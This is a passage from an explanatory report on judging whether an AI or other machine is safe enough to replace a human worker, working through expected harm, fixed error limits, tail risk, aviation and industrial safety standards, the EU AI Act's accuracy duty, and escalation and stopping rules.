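| Uncaught grave errors a year, on average | 4 | 4.4 | 3 |
| Expected harm | 4,490 | 4,400 | 3,270 |
| Within the limit of 4? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of years | 9,160 | 9,190 | 60,270 |

Both machines have lower expected harm than the person, but the fixed limit excludes the machine with independent errors. Over ten years, that machine would make 4,900 fewer minor errors than the person but let four more grave ones through.

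Conditional value at risk excludes the machine with the repeated flaw. Its worst 5% of years consist of the 1% in which the flaw appears and 4% that are ordinary:

(0.01 × 300,270 + 0.04 × 270) ÷ 0.05 = 60,270

The person's errors are independent, so even in the worst 5% of years the person lets through an average of only 8.7 grave errors, about twice the usual number.

How the employer words a fixed limit also matters. If it limited the chance of any uncaught grave error in a year, the machine with the repeated flaw would look much better than the person, at 1% compared with 98%. Wilson and colleagues illustrate a similar effect with hiring tools. They count a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. More variation makes an unfair result over 60% more likely when this ratio averages 85%, but less likely when it averages 75%, because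 the ratio then sometimes lands above the limit by chance.

The weak point in the table is the 1% chance of the flaw appearing. If that chance were above 1.4%, or (4,490 − 270) ÷ 300,000, the machine would do more expected harm than the person. An evaluator who has never seen the flaw cannot tell 1% from 2%. Wilson and colleagues suggest giving a range of probabilities when knowledge is weak. A range of 0.5% to 5% would put the machine's expected harm between 1,770 and 15,270 units, which is too wide to decide whether to replace the person.

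### The break-even points

The original machine in the invented example makes 270 minor errors and 30 grave ones, and notices only three of the grave ones. It does worse than the person by all three rules. For the machine to match the person's 4,490 units of harm, the share of grave errors it notices in time, d, has to satisfy:

270 + 30 × (1 − d) × 1,000 = 4,490

1 − d = 4,220 ÷ 30,000 = 0.141

d = 86%

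In whole errors that is 26 of the 30, and the fixed limit of four gives the same answer.

Noticing errors usually has a cost. Suppose the machine escalates 800 cases, and each one costs two units in staff time and delay, or 1,600 in total:

270 + 1,600 + 30,000 × (1 − d) = 4,490

1 − d = 2,620 ÷ 30,000 = 0.087

d = 91%

The machine now has to catch 28 of its 30 grave errors. Still, one uncaught grave error does as much harm as 500 escalations, so it is worth escalating many cases to catch one more. A machine that caught all 30 could escalate 2,110 cases before it did more harm than the person.

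These sums are correct only if the person who receives an escalated case always handles it correctly. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically expects a chemical plant operator responding to an alarm to fail to take the right action one time in ten in a well-designed system, and one time in a hundred at best. At one in ten, three grave errors would get through even if the machine flagged all 30, and the total would be 270 + 1,600 + 3,000 = 4,870 units, so the machine could never match the person. At one in a hundred, it would have to flag 92% of its grave errors to match the person. A pharmacist reading a flagged prescription may do better or worse than a plant operator, so the employer has to measure how often the pharmacist fails.

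The weight of a grave error has a break-even point too. If it costs C minor errors, the person and the original machine do equal harm when:

490 + 4 × C = 270 + 27 × C

C = 220 ÷ 23 = 9.6

Below about 9.6, the machine is already the better choice, even if it detects no more of its errors than it does now. A job could fall below that figure if its worst possible mistake is a late refund, but not if its worst mistake is a death and a minor one is a wrong pick-up time.

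### Whether to set a strict limit

A strict limit on grave errors can keep a worse arrangement in place. The careless worker described earlier lets 100 grave errors through in 10,000 cases, and the improved machine lets through 12. An employer who insisted on a limit of four would reject the machine and keep the worker, which would result in 88 more grave errors a year. The same limit would do even more harm where there is no service at all and 200 emergencies go untreated.

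Waiting for proof also does harm. If regulators had kept Waymo's cars off the road until they had covered 275 million miles without a death, people would presumably have driven most of those miles instead. By Waymo's own comparison, human drivers would have had about 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death than Waymo's cars over roughly that distance. But nobody knew in advance that the cars would do so well, and waiting would have saved lives if they had done badly.

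People who favour a strict limit distrust the numbers that go into an average. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that average performance is the wrong thing to measure when rare losses are far larger than ordinary ones. Navaie is concerned with catastrophes from advanced AI, but the machine with the repeated flaw poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because almost all of its expected harm comes from an event that the evaluator has never seen. Navaie adds that no finite set of tests can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose system to do, and proposes requiring stricter evidence of safety as the possible failure gets more severe and harder to reverse. Rabanser and colleagues similarly treat any decline in an AI agent's safety measures as a hard constraint.

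There is also a moral objection to averaging. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that weighting one kind of error assumes a patient's death can be compared with the efficiency of a health system, which some philosophers deny. Nothing can compensate someone who has died. But an employer who rejects the comparison still has to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, and so makes the comparison anyway, without writing down a number.

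The objection about careless workers and missing services applies mainly to limits that ignore the human standard. If the limit is the record of whoever would actually do the work otherwise, the improved machine passes in both cases. That limit seems right for errors that kill or ruin people, as long as the evaluator also checks the worst years for a repeated flaw. Expected harm is a good enough guide for errors that money can put right, such as the wrong answer Air Canada's chatbot gave about a fare. The evaluator still has to decide how much evidence to demand, and that decision has to take into account what people lose by waiting.

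### Who bears the errors

All three rules use total harm, regardless of who suffers it. An employer keeps the savings from a replacement, while patients or customers suffer most of the harm from errors. If the employer subtracts the savings from the harm, a system that kills more patients can look better because it is cheap. The evaluator should therefore report savings and harm separately.

A replacement can also move harm from one group to another. Suppose a hospital's machine makes four uncaught grave errors in 10,000 cases, the same rate as a careful person, but all four happen to the tenth of patients who speak little English. The rate for those patients is then 40 in 10,000 instead of four. An employer who looked only at the overall rate would miss this. Setting a limit for each group would reveal it, though smaller groups require a proportionally larger total sample to produce reliable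 rates.

Consent also matters. A passenger who gets into a driverless taxi has chosen the risk, but a pedestrian it might hit has not. People who never agreed to the change have a stronger claim to be no worse off than before.

### Numerical limits in aviation and industry

Engineers have used fixed limits for decades. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator on equipment in large aircraft, sets a limit for each grade of failure.

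| Grade | Example of the effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each grade of failure has to be about 100 times rarer than the one before. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions such as physically implausible failures. A machine with one repeated flaw would have trouble meeting a similar requirement.

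The FAA also considers a failure together with its warning. If a fault would be catastrophic when the crew did not know about it, the combination of the fault and the missing warning has to meet the one-in-a-billion limit. The reasoning is the same as in the harm formula, which multiplies grave errors by the share that go uncaught. For example, if a hidden fault is present one thousandth of the time and becomes catastrophic only when a second part fails, the second part may fail about once in a million hours:

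1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

Nobody can prove such a rate by flying. By the rule of three, it would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, but the FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient because its inputs are uncertain. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding mistakes in the requirements and the design. That process is hard to apply to a language model, whose behaviour comes from training and not from a design that engineers can check line by line.

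Industrial plants rate safety functions, such as an automatic emergency shutdown, on the four levels of the international standard IEC 61508. According to Lundteigen (2026) in *Functional Safety*, a university text, a function that a plant needs less than once a year may fail on 1% to 10% of those occasions at level 1, and on 0.001% to 0.01% at level 4. For a function that works continuously, level 4 allows one to ten dangerous failures per billion hours. Some industries rule out level 4 as unrealistic, though railway signalling often depends on it. Rabanser and colleagues cite level 4 as a failure probability below 0.001%, but Lundteigen gives that figure as the bottom of the range and treats anything lower as unachievable.

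Few machines that replace office workers would come near these limits, and the workers would not either. A machine that misses 14% of its grave errors would not reach level 1 as a safety function, and neither would the careful person, who misses 40%. If the person handles ten cases an hour, four uncaught grave errors in 10,000 cases amount to one every 250 hours, which is 40,000 times the FAA's limit for failures that could kill a few people.

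An employer who copied the numbers from aviation would therefore have to stop the work. Navaie likewise treats one in a billion as an analogy for AI, not a target, because AI lacks aviation's long accident records, well-defined failures and stable conditions. Lundteigen notes that even in the industries they come from, the calculated rates do not cover every type of failure, so each level also has requirements for design, software and working procedures.

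### The European Union's accuracy duty

The EU's AI Act sets no numerical limit. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The high-risk category includes systems in areas such as education, law enforcement and public services, as well as certain medical devices and other regulated products.

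Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, official guideline or court ruling that defined "appropriate". "Accuracy" also has a broader meaning in the Act than in statistics. It means the ability to do the intended task, and assessing it requires considering the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer could therefore comply by reporting missed cancers instead of the share of correct answers. The researchers cite a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Because melanoma is very rare in the general population, a system that always output "no melanoma" could score about as well.

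The Act does not say whether a system has to perform as well as a person, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think that should depend on the system's role. They would require a system that replaces dermatologists' check-ups to outperform dermatologists, but might accept less from one that only supplements visits to a family doctor. They expect a European standard on measuring accuracy, now in preparation, to describe procedures and leave the difficult judgements about acceptable harm to developers, who in most cases also assess their own compliance.

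These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment enters into force. An employer deciding now cannot use compliance with the Act as evidence that a replacement is safe enough. Even after 2027, the employer will have to read the declared figures carefully, because a developer may choose a measure that counts every error the same.

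### Choices short of full replacement

An employer who is unsure can use both the person and the machine. The most cautious step is to automate only the kinds of cases where no error could be grave. For example, a pharmacy could let a system tell customers when their orders will be ready but not let it renew prescriptions.

This fails when cases are sorted wrongly. If the machine gets 8,000 "routine" cases a year and one in 1,000 is actually dangerous, it will face eight dangerous cases that nobody expected it to recognise. Harmless errors can also combine. The FAA warns that individually minor failures can be catastrophic together. A wrong pick-up time becomes serious if the customer has also run out of heart medicine.

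A machine can handle a wider range of cases if it escalates them to a person based on both severity and confidence. This method fails on errors made with high confidence, which never reach the person, and when the person has too much to read. HSE advises plants to put the most urgent alarms first, show operators no more than they can act on, and leave out anything that doesn't deserve their attention.

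Regulators disagree about how well anyone can predict human error. HSE quantifies operators' failures, whereas the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. The FAA instead asks manufacturers to check that crews will notice a warning and have time to act, using pilots and other specialists and sometimes a simulator. An employer can run a similar check by slipping known errors into the escalated cases and counting how many the staff correct.

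Before the machine's decisions affect anyone, it can also run silently alongside the people who do the work. This gives the evaluator real cases and a direct comparison, but it means paying for both. Because people also make mistakes, independent experts need to judge at least the cases where the person and the machine disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. A silent trial cannot show how staff will behave once they rely on the machine, and a year-long trial would have a 99% chance of missing the repeated flaw in the earlier example.

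Before the machine starts work, the employer needs to set a condition for stopping it. Stopping at the first grave error in a year would be too strict, because a machine exactly as good as the careful person would be stopped in 98% of years. Stopping at the ninth would halt such a machine in only about 2% of years, but a machine that makes grave errors twice as often would keep running through 59% of years.

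Only harm that somebody discovers can trigger a stopping condition. The repeated flaw would cause about six grave errors a week, so if each took two months to discover, about 50 would have happened before anyone knew of the first. Stopping also requires somebody to take over the work. Lundteigen writes that plants must always have other measures in place while a safety function is out of service. An employer who has dismissed the whole team has no such measure, and may keep a dangerous machine running because stopping it would end the service.

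Every change to the model calls for a new test. According to Lundteigen, when programmable controllers began to replace electrical relays in the 1980s, plant engineers objected that software faults could stay hidden until particular conditions triggered them, and that changes could introduce new faults. Industry accepted the controllers anyway, with a standard first published in 1998 that covers a system's whole life, including later modifications.

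Repeating the full test of 7,500 cases after each of six updates a year would take 45,000 cases, more than four times what the service handles. A smaller test made up mostly of dangerous cases is more realistic, but developers may tune a model to cases they have seen, so some of the test cases have to stay secret and change from one test to the next. If a supplier updates the model without telling its customers, the employer won't know that a test is due. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of every change and let the employer keep the old version until the new one has passed.
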